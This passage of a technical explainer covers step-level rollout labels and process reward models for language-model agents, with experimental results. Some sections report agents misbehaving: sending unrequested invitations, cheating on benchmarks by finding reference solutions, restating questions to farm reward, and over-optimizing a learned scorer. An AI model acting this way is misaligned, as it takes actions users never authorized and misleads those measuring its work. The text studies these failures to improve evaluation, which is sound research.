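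The order was different when the process reward models picked the best of eight solutions. The model trained on rollout labels averaged 65.9%, the one trained on the judge's labels 65.3%, and the one trained on human labels 64.9%. These gaps are small, and taking the most common answer beat all three at 66.2%. Still, a label that estimates a policy's chance of success seems better suited to predicting success than to finding errors.

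We can only infer that agents are affected in the same way. The cause should be the same, since an agent also fails on hard tasks after good steps and recovers from mistakes on easy ones. But the error rates don't carry over, because they were measured against human judgments of correctness, which can differ from a better agent's success rates. Agents also face irreversible actions, such as payments, from which even a strong rollout policy can't recover. A direct test would run a weak and a strong agent from the same saved states and count how often their labels ranked the actions differently.

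### Stronger and mixed rollout policies

The simplest remedy is to have a stronger agent run the rollouts. This gives useful labels on tasks the original agent can't finish, and in the example it ranks the form above scrolling. But on easy tasks, it can hide mistakes. Ding and colleagues conclude that the rollout policy's skill should match the task's difficulty, since a policy that always succeeds gives as little information as one that always fails.

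Using a stronger model for the rollouts can also be expensive. Labeling a 20-step run with five rollouts per step takes 950 extra actions, as calculated earlier. If the stronger model costs ten times as much per action, those rollouts cost as much as 475 complete runs by the original agent. The total may be somewhat lower if the stronger model finishes in fewer steps. The environment costs the same per action whichever model is acting, so the price difference matters less for tasks with slow tests or page loads.

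One way to save money is to use the stronger model only where it is needed. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *ReARTeR* for questions that need several searches. The ordinary model first attempts each question several times, and if every attempt fails, they switch to a stronger model for that question. They discard questions that neither model ever answers correctly and those that the ordinary model always answers correctly.

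The switch to the strong agent should cover the whole task, not single steps. Suppose the weak agent's labels for two successive steps are 0.25 and 0, and we replace only the 0 with the strong agent's label of 0.8. The second step then appears to raise the chance of success by 0.55, but most or all of that rise comes from changing the agent.

Mixing rollouts from both agents at every step avoids these jumps. In the search example, an equal mixture scores the form 0.575 and scrolling 0.55. The form scores higher only if the strong agent runs at least 46% of the rollouts. Saving the two success rates separately is more informative than averaging them. If the strong agent usually succeeds after a step and the weak agent usually fails, the step is good but the weak agent doesn't yet know how to use it, and an average would hide this.

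### Helpers that tell actions apart

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the best rollout policy is the one that best distinguishes between the agent's possible actions, which need not be the strongest. They call it a prover, and it is a separate helper that runs rollouts but isn't itself trained. The reward for a step is

Q_agent(s,a) + α × A_helper(s,a)

where A_helper is the helper's advantage and α is a weight. The agent's own chance of success remains in the formula, so training doesn't simply teach the agent to imitate the helper.

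The theory requires that the helper's advantages vary enough among the agent's likely actions and not conflict too much with the agent's own advantages. A helper's advantages are near zero when it is so weak that it fails after every action or so strong that it succeeds after every action.

When Setlur and colleagues rewarded an agent with a strong helper's chance of success instead of the helper's advantage, the agent learned to restate the question and never solve it. The helper could still solve the problem after each restatement, so each one earned a high reward.

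They also show that using the agent's own advantages as the extra reward adds nothing. Training on final results already pushes each action, on average, in proportion to its advantage, so adding the advantage again changes only the size of the update. This argument applies to exact values. VinePPO and Branching Policy Optimization still gain from extra rollouts because the rollouts reduce the noise in their estimates.

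An easy way to make a somewhat stronger helper is to let the agent try K times and count a success if any attempt succeeds. Its chance of success is

1 − (1 − Q)^K

where Q is the agent's own chance. If two actions have success rates of 0.02 and 0.10, a helper with four attempts has rates of 0.08 and 0.34, so the gap grows from 0.08 to 0.27. With 32 attempts, actions at 0.6 and 0.8 both come out at almost exactly 1, and the gap disappears.

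This kind of helper can't correct a reversed ranking, because its formula always increases with Q and so never changes the order of two actions. If we apply it to existing labels, it also magnifies their sampling error along with the gap.

Setlur and colleagues tested helpers on mathematics problems with Gemma models. When a 2-billion-parameter model searched for solutions, a helper with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32. The 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its helper than with itself. In reinforcement learning, the 2-billion-parameter model was the best helper for both agents, and final accuracy was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone. The agents outperformed their helpers within a few updates, but the helpers' rewards remained useful. So a weaker rollout policy isn't always a disadvantage, provided it supplements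 the agent's own results.

In the search example, the strong agent fails the second condition because it ranks the two actions in the opposite order from the weak agent. If the weak agent chooses each action half the time, the strong agent's advantages are +0.175 for the form and −0.175 for scrolling. The rewards are then 0.2 + 0.175α and 0.5 − 0.175α, so the form gets the higher reward only if α is above about 0.86. A weight that high would at first lower the agent's success rate from 50% to 20%, and it helps only if the agent then learns to use the form.

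Running a second policy also takes more time and computation. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, compared ordinary labels from eight rollouts with labels that also used four rollouts by a smaller helper model. The added rollouts raised labeling time by 17% and the number of generated tokens by 138%, so the helper must have written nearly three times as much per rollout as the main model. A process reward model trained on the combined labels scored 49.6 instead of 38.8 on PRMBench, a test of error detection, and the solutions it picked were correct 47.2% of the time instead of 45.4%. For agents, the four extra rollouts would also increase environment time by about half, regardless of the helper's size.

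### Hints, later states and discarded tasks

A hint can make the current agent a stronger rollout policy without a second model. In *SPROUT*, the search method decides whether to give the agent guidance at the start of a continuation. Labels from guided rollouts estimate how often the agent succeeds with guidance. They can still help compare actions if every action gets the same hint. Advice on how to set filters would help the weak agent use the search form, so the labels would better reflect the form's value. But if a hint named the right shoe, the labels would not reveal bad searches, because the agent could find the shoe after almost any action.

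Starting from later states makes the task shorter, so a weak agent may succeed often enough to give useful labels. We could first label and train on the last few steps of successful runs, then move the starting point back as the agent improves. By the time we label the early steps, the agent can finish the remaining ones. This requires at least one successful run, which a person or another agent can supply if necessary.

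A failed run may also contain a useful state. *Returning to Development States* reports that on one coding task, continuing from saved midpoints rescued 67% of failed runs, while independent attempts succeeded 38% of the time overall. A failed run could get up to two continuations, which may explain part of the difference. But in another comparison, continuing from midpoints did worse than independent attempts, succeeding in only 6 of 25 cases, because good midpoints were too rare. Starting rollouts later in a failed run may therefore still leave most labels at zero.

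Dropping tasks on which every rollout fails avoids teaching a process reward model that all their steps are bad. But it removes the hardest tasks, where guidance on individual steps could help most, and it removes some solvable tasks by chance. If the agent succeeds on a task 5% of the time, eight rollouts all fail with probability 66%. When at least one succeeds, we keep the task, but its observed success rate then averages 15%, three times the true rate. We can avoid this overestimate by running new rollouts for the labels instead of reusing the ones that selected the task.

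### Adjusting labels for the policy's skill

Ding and colleagues correct labels by dividing the success rate after a step by the model's success rate on the whole problem, capping the result at 1. If an agent completes a task 40% of the time from the beginning and 30% of the time after a step, the corrected label is 0.75. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time from the beginning and 60% after the step gets the same label. This makes labels from different agents and tasks easier to compare.

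The correction doesn't fix a wrong ranking of two actions in the same state, because it divides both labels by the same number. If the weak agent completes the shopping task 35% of the time, the corrected labels are 0.57 for the form and 1 for scrolling. Capping labels at 1 also hides differences between good steps, since every step that raises the chance of success above its starting level gets a 1. If the agent never completes the task, the correction is undefined because it divides by zero.

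*SCAN* uses these corrected labels only near the predicted error and hard labels elsewhere. It also labels only problems that the model solves reasonably often. Together, these measures reduced the share of wrongly labeled solutions from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 51.8% to 29.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Qwen's smaller improvement makes sense because many of its errors came from recovering on easy problems, which *SCAN* keeps. A process reward model trained on 101,000 solutions labeled by a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as the 56.5 scored by the model trained on human labels.

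Xie and colleagues account for recovery by using a language model to check whether a later step in each successful rollout explicitly corrects the labeled one. If so, they count the rollout as a failure. In the earlier shopping run, the two rollouts in which the agent noticed the wrong color would count as failures, and the label of the wrong click would fall from 0.25 to 0. This is useful if the process reward model is meant to detect mistakes, but the label no longer estimates the chance of success, because the agent could recover from the wrong click.

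Xie and colleagues also used the process reward model to revise its own training labels. After each round, the model's prediction replaces any label that differs from it by more than a set amount. Correcting for recovery raised the ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3, and the revisions raised it further to 57.4. Training on its own predictions could make the model more confident in errors it has already learned. They did not test whether the improved scores help in reinforcement learning.

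A judge can also filter the rollout labels. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on the location of the first error. About 40% remained, and a model trained on them detected errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Requiring agreement removes many wrong labels caused by the rollout policy, but it probably also removes cases where the rollouts revealed something the judge had missed. For agents, that could include a hidden coupon or an out-of-stock product.

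### Without a stronger agent

Developers of the most capable agents have no stronger model to run the rollouts. They can still use the agent's own rollouts to estimate which action gives it the best chance of success, and they can update the labels as it improves. But a good first step gets the same low label as a dead end if the agent can't yet complete the rest of the route.

More rollouts help only if the agent sometimes succeeds. At a success rate of 1%, it takes 69 rollouts from a step to have an even chance of seeing at least one success. A 20-step run has 19 steps that need rollouts, which brings the total to about 1,300. If the agent never succeeds, the information has to come from another source, such as a person who completes the task once, an easier version of the task, or an outcome check that gives credit for partial progress.

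## What a success rate does not show about a step

A label can mislead even when a capable agent runs a thousand rollouts after every step and the label is almost exactly that agent's true chance of success. It hides mistakes that the agent recovers from. It also measures only how often the outcome check accepts the result, so a step can be pointless, harmful or sound without changing the label.

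### A useless step

The shopping agent has found the right shoe and has an 80% chance of success when it opens the store's "About us" page. If it still has enough turns to finish, its chance stays at 80%, so this step gets a label of 0.8. If training rewards each step by its label, the agent can get a reward of 0.8 for each unnecessary click.

Scoring each step by the change in the label removes this reward, since 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, but necessary steps can also score zero. Xi and colleagues describe an agent that has to leave a page and log in before it can post a comment there. If the rollout policy always logs in when it needs to, its chance of success is the same before and after it opens the login page, so opening that page gets the same zero as a pointless detour.

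A discount can distinguish steps that have the same success rate but leave different numbers of actions to take. It multiplies the reward for success by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each action the rollout takes. Suppose the shopping agent needs five more actions and its rollouts always take the shortest route. The last column subtracts 0.01 from the reward for each action instead of discounting it.

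| Agent's next action | Actions left afterward | Plain label | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 | Cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 5 | 0.80 | 0.761 | 0.619 | 0.75 |
| clicks the right color | 4 | 0.80 | 0.768 | 0.652 | 0.76 |
| scrolls to no effect | 5 | 0.80 | 0.761 | 0.619 | 0.75 |
| opens "About us" and must go back | 6 | 0.80 | 0.753 | 0.588 | 0.74 |

At γ = 0.95, the necessary click raises the label by 0.033, the scroll leaves it unchanged, and the detour lowers it by 0.031. These differences are tiny compared with the sampling error. The gap between the click and the scroll would equal two standard errors only with about 760 rollouts after each action. Recording the number of remaining actions separately takes far fewer rollouts. If that number has a standard deviation of one, ten rollouts per action, of which about eight succeed, are enough for a difference of one action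 to equal two standard errors.

Discounting can also give a hasty route a higher value than a more reliable one. Suppose that checking the order before paying takes three extra actions and raises the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.9. At γ = 0.95, the route with the check has a value of 0.629, compared with 0.652 without it. Raising γ to 0.99 reverses the ranking, with values of 0.839 and 0.768.

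### Damage that the outcome check ignores

A user asks an agent to move a review meeting to 11 a.m. The agent moves it and, without being asked, sends new invitations to partners outside the company. If the outcome check reads only the meeting time, the step gets a label near 1.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program compared everything the agent changed or sent with a list of what the user had authorized. Of the runs counted as achieving the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized action. That figure is somewhat inflated because 45 of the tasks have no goal to check, so every run on them was counted. Those tasks are deliberately ambiguous, and the agent should ask a question before acting. On the other 156 tasks, the figure was 4.1%.

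In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) report much higher rates for customer-service agents, with violations in 27–78% of successful runs, depending on the model and the kind of task. But they also counted false statements to the customer, such as an invented refund policy, and relied on GPT-5 to find the violations. When they counted successful runs with violations as failures, the share of tasks that an agent solved in all four attempts fell from 18–58% to 2–24%.

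The change in value doesn't reveal such damage, and a discount penalizes the invitations no more than any other wasted action. A stricter check that fails any run containing an unauthorized message does reveal it, because every rollout after the invitations then fails and the label drops to zero. The check has to cover the entire run, because the agent sent the invitations before the rollout began and a check of the rollout alone would miss them.

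Another option is to subtract a penalty from the label of the step that sent the invitations. The program already identifies the unauthorized action, so no rollouts are needed to find it, and later steps keep informative labels. Someone still has to decide the size of the penalty, since a list of authorized actions doesn't show how much harm each violation causes.

### Errors in the outcome check

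In one WebArena task, the agent must find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent answered 45 minutes plus 8 minutes, and the language model that checks answers accepted it. If rollouts often end with this answer, every step leading to it gets a label that is too high, including the step that found the wrong driving time.

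Suppose a check wrongly accepts a share f of failures and wrongly rejects a share m of successes. A step with true success rate p then gets an average label of

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, true rates of 0.6 and 0.3 become 0.52 and 0.31. The gap shrinks by 30%, but the order stays the same.

A value of 0.2 for m is realistic for some web tasks. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed GPT-5.5 runs marked as failed on 165 tasks in four setups, and found that the automatic check had rejected between 15.5% and 24.6% of the runs that actually succeeded. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks, and found that 10.7% were successes and another 4.7% came from broken tasks. The type of check seems to matter. In the second review, 5 of the 23 WebArena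 runs were wrongly rejected successes, compared with none of the 24 runs from WorkArena, which checks database records. Both audits covered only recorded failures, so they don't show how often the checks accept bad work.

The formula assumes that errors occur at random, but the same check judges every rollout of a task. If the check rejects the agent's usual way of writing the answer, all the rollouts fail and every step gets a zero, however many rollouts we run.

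Exploitable checks do more harm, because they favor particular actions. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing runs, mostly using language models as judges. They confirmed cheating by Claude Fable 5 on 73% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks they compared, and by its successor, Fable 5.1, on 11%. The figures were 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Many cases involved finding the reference solution. The test conditions differed between models, so the figures don't measure a model's general tendency to cheat.

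If an agent finds the reference solution at step 5, its chance of passing may jump from 0.2 to nearly 1. Both the label and the change in value then mark step 5 as the best step of the run. A discount or a penalty per action favors copying the solution even more, since copying is usually faster than solving the task.

Of these remedies, only repairing the check helps. If the program has kept each rollout's final state and full record, it can apply the corrected check without running the agent again. But if the repair removes something from the environment, such as a leaked solution, the program has to repeat the rollouts. One of Luo and colleagues' repairs blocked the known route to some information but left another route open, so they also tested repairs with new attempts.

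### A sound step after a fatal mistake

Suppose the shopping agent has to buy the shoes and update the phone number in the user's account. It buys the wrong pair, which the store won't take back, and then enters the phone number correctly. Every rollout from that point fails, so the phone number step is labeled zero, the same as if the agent had mistyped the number.

When a run can no longer succeed, a step's success rate is zero. The change in value is also zero, which at least doesn't mark the step as a mistake. Discounting doesn't change a label of zero, and a stricter success check leaves more runs with no chance of success. A penalty for each action would make giving up immediately the best choice in such a run.

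Partial credit helps show progress even when the whole task fails. Gan and colleagues divide each task into subgoals that a reviewer can verify, and measure progress as the share achieved. Suppose the purchase and the phone number each count for half, and the rollout policy enters the number correctly 80% of the time but never completes the purchase. The label then rises from 0.4 before the phone number is updated to 0.5 after it is updated correctly. However, an agent can earn credit for the easy half of a task while always failing the half the user cares about.

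### Human labels in AgentProcessBench

People can distinguish all these steps if they have suitable instructions. AgentProcessBench, the set of human-labeled agent runs introduced earlier, contains 200 tasks, 50 from each of its four sources, and five models attempted each one. Fan and colleagues used three labels:

- +1 for a step that is correct and advances the task, such as a valid tool call or the correction of an earlier mistake.
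- 0 for a reasonable step with little effect, such as following a valid link that returns an error.
- −1 for a step that is wrong or harmful, such as misreading a result, breaking a policy or repeating a failed action unchanged.

The table compares these labels with rollout labels, assuming the faulty checks described above.

| Step | Rollout label | Likely human label |
|---|---|---|
| opens "About us" | 0.8, unchanged | 0 |
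| sends unrequested invitations | near 1 | −1 |
| gives the 53-minute answer | 1 | −1 |
| updates the phone number after buying the wrong shoe | 0 | +1 |

Every step that depends on an uncorrected mistake gets a −1. The phone number gets a +1 because it doesn't depend on the earlier mistake.

The two experts agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767, which corrects for chance agreement. A separate group relabeled 100 runs without the language models' opinions that the original annotators had received, and their labels matched the originals for 84.1% of steps. The labels are therefore fairly reproducible, but about one in six might change with different annotators.

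Fan and colleagues then had 20 language models label the same steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched 81.6% of the human labels and correctly identified the first error, or that there was none, in 65.8% of the runs. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, also with extended reasoning, reached 68.5% and 52.0%. The models labeled too many steps correct and were least accurate on neutral ones. These results date from March 2026, and newer models may do better.

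People and rollouts also differ in how they treat hidden information. The models are instructed to judge a step only by what the agent could have known at the time, whereas a rollout label depends on the actual state. If the store has just sold its last pair but the page still lists it as available, clicking "Add to cart" gets a label near zero, even though it was the sensible choice. This does little harm to training over many runs, because the pair is usually in stock, but it makes the label a poor measure of that one decision.

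No study appears to have compared rollout labels with human labels on the same agent steps. *TrajAudit* (2026) makes part of this comparison. Its annotators marked the earliest decisive error in failed coding runs, with a kappa of 0.78, then replaced that step with a corrected one and let the agent continue. The results support the claim that the marked steps contributed to the failures. A full comparison would also continue from the uncorrected step, since the agent might succeed on a second try without the correction.

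AgentProcessBench could supply the steps for such a study. Three of its four sources use a local copy of Wikipedia or simulated tools, so a program could probably rebuild the states and start rollouts from them. The states from the fourth source, GAIA, are harder to rebuild because its agents searched the live web. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) uses two more sets of human labels for computer-use agents. CUARewardBench marks the key good and bad actions in desktop runs, and CUAStepBench labels every step in runs covering 177 applications.

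### Forecasting success or judging the step

Xi and colleagues argue that labels for agents should forecast success. If an agent clicks the wrong link and immediately presses the back button, labeling the click incorrect isn't very informative, because the mistake did little harm. A success rate shows how much a step matters. Judging only correctness can also reward giving up. In AgentProcessBench, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often quit before it could make more mistakes.

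Zhang and colleagues take the opposing view in work on mathematics. They say that a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, while a value model should predict future success. Rollouts produce labels for a value model. Zhang and colleagues found that many existing process reward models gave the final answer the lowest score in a solution, which suggests that the models had partly learned to judge answers instead of steps. For agents, a judgment of correctness is also useful because it can include rules that the outcome check omits, and because it doesn't change when a different agent continues the task.

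Some human labels combine a judgment that a step was wrong with an estimate of its effect on the chance of success. Gan and colleagues asked reviewers to find the earliest error that "materially reduces the chance of completing the task" within the remaining actions. Rollouts could directly test the reviewers' estimate that the chance fell, but they can't test whether an agent had permission to send an email.

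Forecasts of success suit training when the outcome check covers everything the user cares about, but judgments of whether a step is correct are better for reviewing a particular run, or when an action can do harm that the check doesn't cover.

Human labels and rollout labels can also be combined. *DuaShepherd* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained one model on OpenAI's human labels for mathematics and another on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, then multiplied their scores. On ProcessBench, the F1 score for finding errors was 57.5 for the first model, 25.3 for the second and 63.0 for the product. The gain was smaller for picking the best of 64 solutions. With the weakest of three solvers, accuracy rose from 47.2% for either model alone to 49.8% for the product. With the strongest, it rose from 82.0% for the better model to 82.4%, still below the 84.0% from taking the most common answer.

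For agents, multiplying a step's success rate by its correctness score would correct the score of the unrequested invitations, because a low correctness score would offset the high success rate. It wouldn't correct the score of the phone number step, since a perfect correctness score times a success rate of zero is still zero. Keeping the two numbers separate preserves the information that the step was sound but the run could no longer succeed.

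## Training step scorers and agents on the labels

Rollouts label only the steps they start from. Developers train a process reward model, or scorer, on these labels so that they can score other steps without more rollouts. The scorer can choose among an agent's proposed actions or supply the reward for further training. Several groups report large gains, but their agents often also had more training, or more attempts per task, than the agents they were compared with. The gain from the labels themselves is therefore smaller than the reported gains and harder to measure.

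### What the scorer learns

A scorer is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces one number. Its input is the agent context followed by the proposed action, and its target is the label. The scorer doesn't receive the environment state. If the same click succeeds 90% of the time on days when a hidden coupon is active and 10% on other days, and both kinds of day are equally common, the scorer's best prediction is 0.5.

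Training adjusts the scorer to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the labels. For a label y and a prediction q, the squared error is (q − y)². Another common choice is cross-entropy:

loss = −[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)]

This works for soft labels as well as for 0 and 1. For a label of 0.75, the loss is 0.56 at q = 0.75 and 0.65 at q = 0.9.

With either loss, the best prediction for an input is the average label of all steps with that input. Averaging cancels some of the sampling error in the labels, so a scorer trained on many similar steps can be more accurate than its labels. Bias remains, so the scorer learns a weak agent's success rates if that agent ran the rollouts, and it learns inflated values if the labels are hard.

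A pairwise loss compares two actions from the same state:

loss = −log σ(q₁ − q₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here q₁ is the score of the action with the higher label. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so they can rank actions but aren't success rates. States with only one recorded action can't be used for this loss.

Xi and colleagues combine squared error with a penalty for getting the change between successive steps wrong:

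loss = ½(M_t − Q_t)² + β[(M_t − M_{t−1}) − (Q_t − Q_{t−1})]²

M_t is the prediction for step t, Q_t is its target, and β is a weight, set to 1 in the paper. In the failed shopping run, the label fell from 0.88 to 0.25 at the wrong click. For these two steps, one scorer might predict 0.73 and 0.40, and another 0.73 and 0.10. Both are off by 0.15 at each step, so their ordinary squared errors are equal. But the first predicts a drop of 0.33, while the second predicts the correct drop of 0.63, so the extra penalty applies only to the first.

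### How the scorer is used

The simplest use of a step scorer is to have the agent propose several actions at each turn and execute only the one with the highest score. This needs no snapshots, because the other candidates never run. A scorer can also pick the best of several complete attempts, but each attempt then needs its own copy of the environment.

During training, the scorer can replace or supplement the final result as the reward. Xi and colleagues used their scorer this way with PPO on BabyAI and TextCraft, a crafting game, and report steadier improvement than with other scorers. The agent can also learn from comparisons between its own actions, as in Choudhury's AgentPRM.

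### Three rounds on ALFWorld

Choudhury trained both an agent and a scorer from Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. The agent first learned to imitate recorded runs in ALFWorld. Each round then had three stages:

1. The agent attempts the training games many times, and a program computes labels by pooling attempts with identical histories.
2. The scorer learns to predict these labels, with cross-entropy as the loss.
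3. The agent writes two responses at each of many recorded states. The scorer ranks them, and direct preference optimization makes the better one more likely. A penalty keeps the agent close to its version from the previous round.

The third stage takes no actions in the environment. The penalty is necessary because the scorer learned from the previous agent's attempts and may be inaccurate for an agent that behaves very differently.

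The table shows results on 134 games in unfamiliar rooms. In the last column, the agent wrote 16 candidates at every turn and the scorer chose one.

| Agent | Success | Average actions | Success with best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| after imitation | 64.9% | 14.9 | 67.9% |
| after round 1 | 73.9% | 14.0 | 84.3% |
| after round 2 | 85.8% | 12.6 | 88.8% |
| after round 3 | 88.1% | 12.7 | 91.0% |

The gain over the three rounds is far too large to be due to chance, but the third round added only three games. Choosing among candidates helped most after the first round, when it added 14 games. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 76.1% without any training on the games.

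Choudhury also trained a scorer with the pairwise loss. It had far fewer examples, because most states occurred in only one attempt, but the resulting agents did about as well. This is mildly encouraging for pairwise training, which might do better with data collected by branching.

The experiment shows that the whole procedure works, but not how much the step labels added, because it has no comparison agent that practiced on the same games but learned only from final results. Many of the labels were also crude. The setup description lists 10,000 attempts per round, but a later comparison lists 70,000 for the same first-round result of 73.9%. Even 70,000 is only about 21 per game, so most labels late in a run probably came from a single attempt, and the scorer had to average across similar situations.

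How the agent practiced mattered as much as the scorer, because better labels can't help with good actions that the agent never proposes. In the first round, Choudhury kept the scorer and the starting agent the same but took half of the states in stage 3 from an expert's runs, which raised peak success from 73.9% to 82%. Adding a prompt that told the agent to try different strategies, and removing that prompt from the training text, raised the peak to 84%.

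A variant called InversePRM replaced the outcome labels with 10,000 expert runs, which the scorer learned to tell apart from the agent's own. The agent won 82.8% of games after one round and 86.6% after two, one game more than with outcome labels.

### When the score rises and success falls

In another run, Choudhury trained the scorer on only 10,000 attempts and kept training the agent against it. After 400 training steps, the agent's real success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while its average score on validation data kept rising. The agent was learning to produce actions that the scorer overrated, which is called over-optimization or reward hacking.

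Even random errors cause some of this. Suppose 16 candidate actions are equally good, and the scorer's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will be about 0.18 too high on average, because picking the highest score favors positive errors. The harm is limited when the agent only chooses among 16 of its usual actions, but training repeats the selection thousands of times and moves the agent toward actions whose scores are too high. For example, if longer search queries happened to succeed more often in the recorded runs, the shopping agent might learn to write queries so long that they match no product.

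To detect the problem, Choudhury trained several scorers on different parts of the data, hoping they would give overrated actions different scores. But all their scores kept rising, probably because the scorers made similar errors. The dependable check is to run the agent on validation tasks during training and keep the version with the highest real success rate. This takes environment time, but far less than labeling.

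More data also helps. In a separate test with 10,000 attempts, the agent's success rate fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then changed the label to an equal mixture of the agent's own value and the advantage of a reference agent with a 65% success rate, similar to the helper rewards of Setlur and colleagues. Training became stable, and the success rate reached 82%. However, the reference agent's values came from 70,000 additional attempts, so the test doesn't show that the mixture works better than collecting more data.

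### A learned scorer in place of live rollouts

Xiong and colleagues tested how much accuracy a scorer loses compared with live rollouts. They collected 70,000 WebShop actions by Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, labeled them with rollouts, and trained a Llama-2-7B scorer on the labels with squared error. They ran their training method, IPR, with the scorer's predictions instead of rollout labels. The table gives average rewards on a scale of 0 to 100. The first row is ETO, which compares only complete runs.

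| Source of step labels | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (ETO) | 67.4 | 68.9 | 66.2 |
| learned scorer | 68.9 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
| live rollouts | 71.3 | 72.2 | 72.0 |

On average, the scorer preserved about 60% of the gain from live rollouts. It did best with Llama-3-8B, although its training data included none of that model's actions. With 200 test tasks, each gap is small enough to be partly chance, but the order is the same for all three agents.

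The last two rows are a useful test of label quality, because the two versions of IPR build their training pairs the same way and differ only in where the labels come from. More accurate labels appear to add 1.4 to 2.4 points. The gap between the first two rows is harder to interpret, because IPR also collects extra runs that branch off the expert's.

The scorer doesn't necessarily save rollouts for the first agent. IPR starts from 1,624 expert runs of at most 10 turns, so four rounds need at most about 81,000 labels if the program labels the expert's actions once and the agent's actions in every round. Training the scorer takes 70,000 labels, which is close to that limit. Developers save rollouts when they reuse the scorer for other agents in the same environment.

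### Tasks outside the training data

A scorer would be more useful if it also worked in environments without any labels. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained one on WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, a simulation of science experiments, and tested it on six other sets of tasks as well. They labeled states with a tree search:

1. Starting from the first state, follow the branches with the highest average results so far, with a bonus for those the search has rarely visited.
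2. At the end of that path, have the agent propose several actions, and merge any duplicates.
3. Run continuations from each new state to the end of the task and average their results.
4. Update the averages of all earlier states on the path, and repeat.

They dropped states with few visits and trained an 8-billion-parameter scorer on the averages for the remaining states, using squared-error loss. These labels are probably somewhat higher than the agent's ordinary success rate because the search returns more often to promising branches.

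In the test, an untrained Llama-3-8B agent made five attempts at each task, and a scorer chose one. The outcome scorer in the table learned only from the results of 16 complete runs per task, and the judge is a language model with no special training. The scores mostly measure the share of a task the agent completed.

| Tasks | In scorer's training | One attempt | Tree-search scorer | Outcome scorer | Judge |
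|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | yes | 57.8 | 62.4 | 60.5 | 55.6 |
| ALFWorld | yes | 51.1 | 67.7 | 61.8 | 59.0 |
| SciWorld | yes | 48.5 | 50.1 | 35.4 | 29.3 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | no | 52.1 | 70.6 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| Jericho (text games) | no | 22.5 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 20.3 |
| PDDL (planning games) | no | 37.7 | 33.3 | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| Maze | no | 52.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| ToolQuery | no | 76.1 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 83.1 |
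| ToolOperation | no | 41.6 | 43.9 | 38.8 | 41.9 |
| Weighted average | | 52.7 | 61.5 | 54.7 | 52.1 |

Using the tree-search scorer gave better results than a single attempt on five of the six new task sets. Maze scores change in steps of 4 points, which suggests that the large gain there is based on only 25 mazes. BabyAI resembles two of the training environments, as Xia and colleagues point out, so its large gain is weaker evidence about performance on unfamiliar tasks.

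Having five attempts to choose from doesn't by itself explain the gain, since the judge also chose among five and did no better than a single attempt. The single attempt always used the agent's most likely actions, while the five attempts had to vary. On SciWorld, this variation seems to have made typical attempts much worse, so the comparison with a single attempt may understate how well the scorer chose.

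The advantage over the outcome scorer comes closer to measuring what step labels add, but the tree search and the 16 complete runs also gave the two scorers different amounts of experience. The advantage also depends on the task. When Xia and colleagues used an agent that had learned the three training tasks by imitation, both scorers reached 94.8% on ALFWorld, compared with 71.6% for a single attempt. On WebShop, the step-labeled scorer still led, 71.0 to 66.4.

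The scorer also helped other agents, although all its labels came from rollouts by an 8-billion-parameter model. The average for Llama-3-70B rose from 62.4 to 74.9. Choosing among complete attempts avoids much of the problem with weak rollout policies discussed earlier, because little or nothing is left for the policy to do at the end of a run. With Qwen2.5-14B, however, the scorer's choices lowered the ToolQuery score from 80.0 to 48.3.

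The scorer relied mainly on the actions. Removing either the agent's reasoning or the environment's responses from the scorer's input hardly changed the average, and removing both lowered it from 61.5 to 58.3.

### Labels or more practice

The most informative experiments give every method the same experience and vary only how it learns from that experience. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, come close to this. They ran a tree search with Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter agent, and used the data for every method in the table. Their scorer has 1.3 billion parameters. It learns from pairs of actions through direct preference optimization, and the score of an action is

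β × [log π(a|s) − log π_ref(a|s)]

where π is the scorer after training and π_ref is the same model before training. At each turn, it chose among five candidate actions. The table gives average rewards from 0 to 1.

| Method | WebShop | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| untrained agent | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| agent imitates successful runs | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| ETO | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| best of five complete attempts, by true reward | 0.50 | 0.34 |
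| scorer chooses each action | 0.61 | 0.35 |

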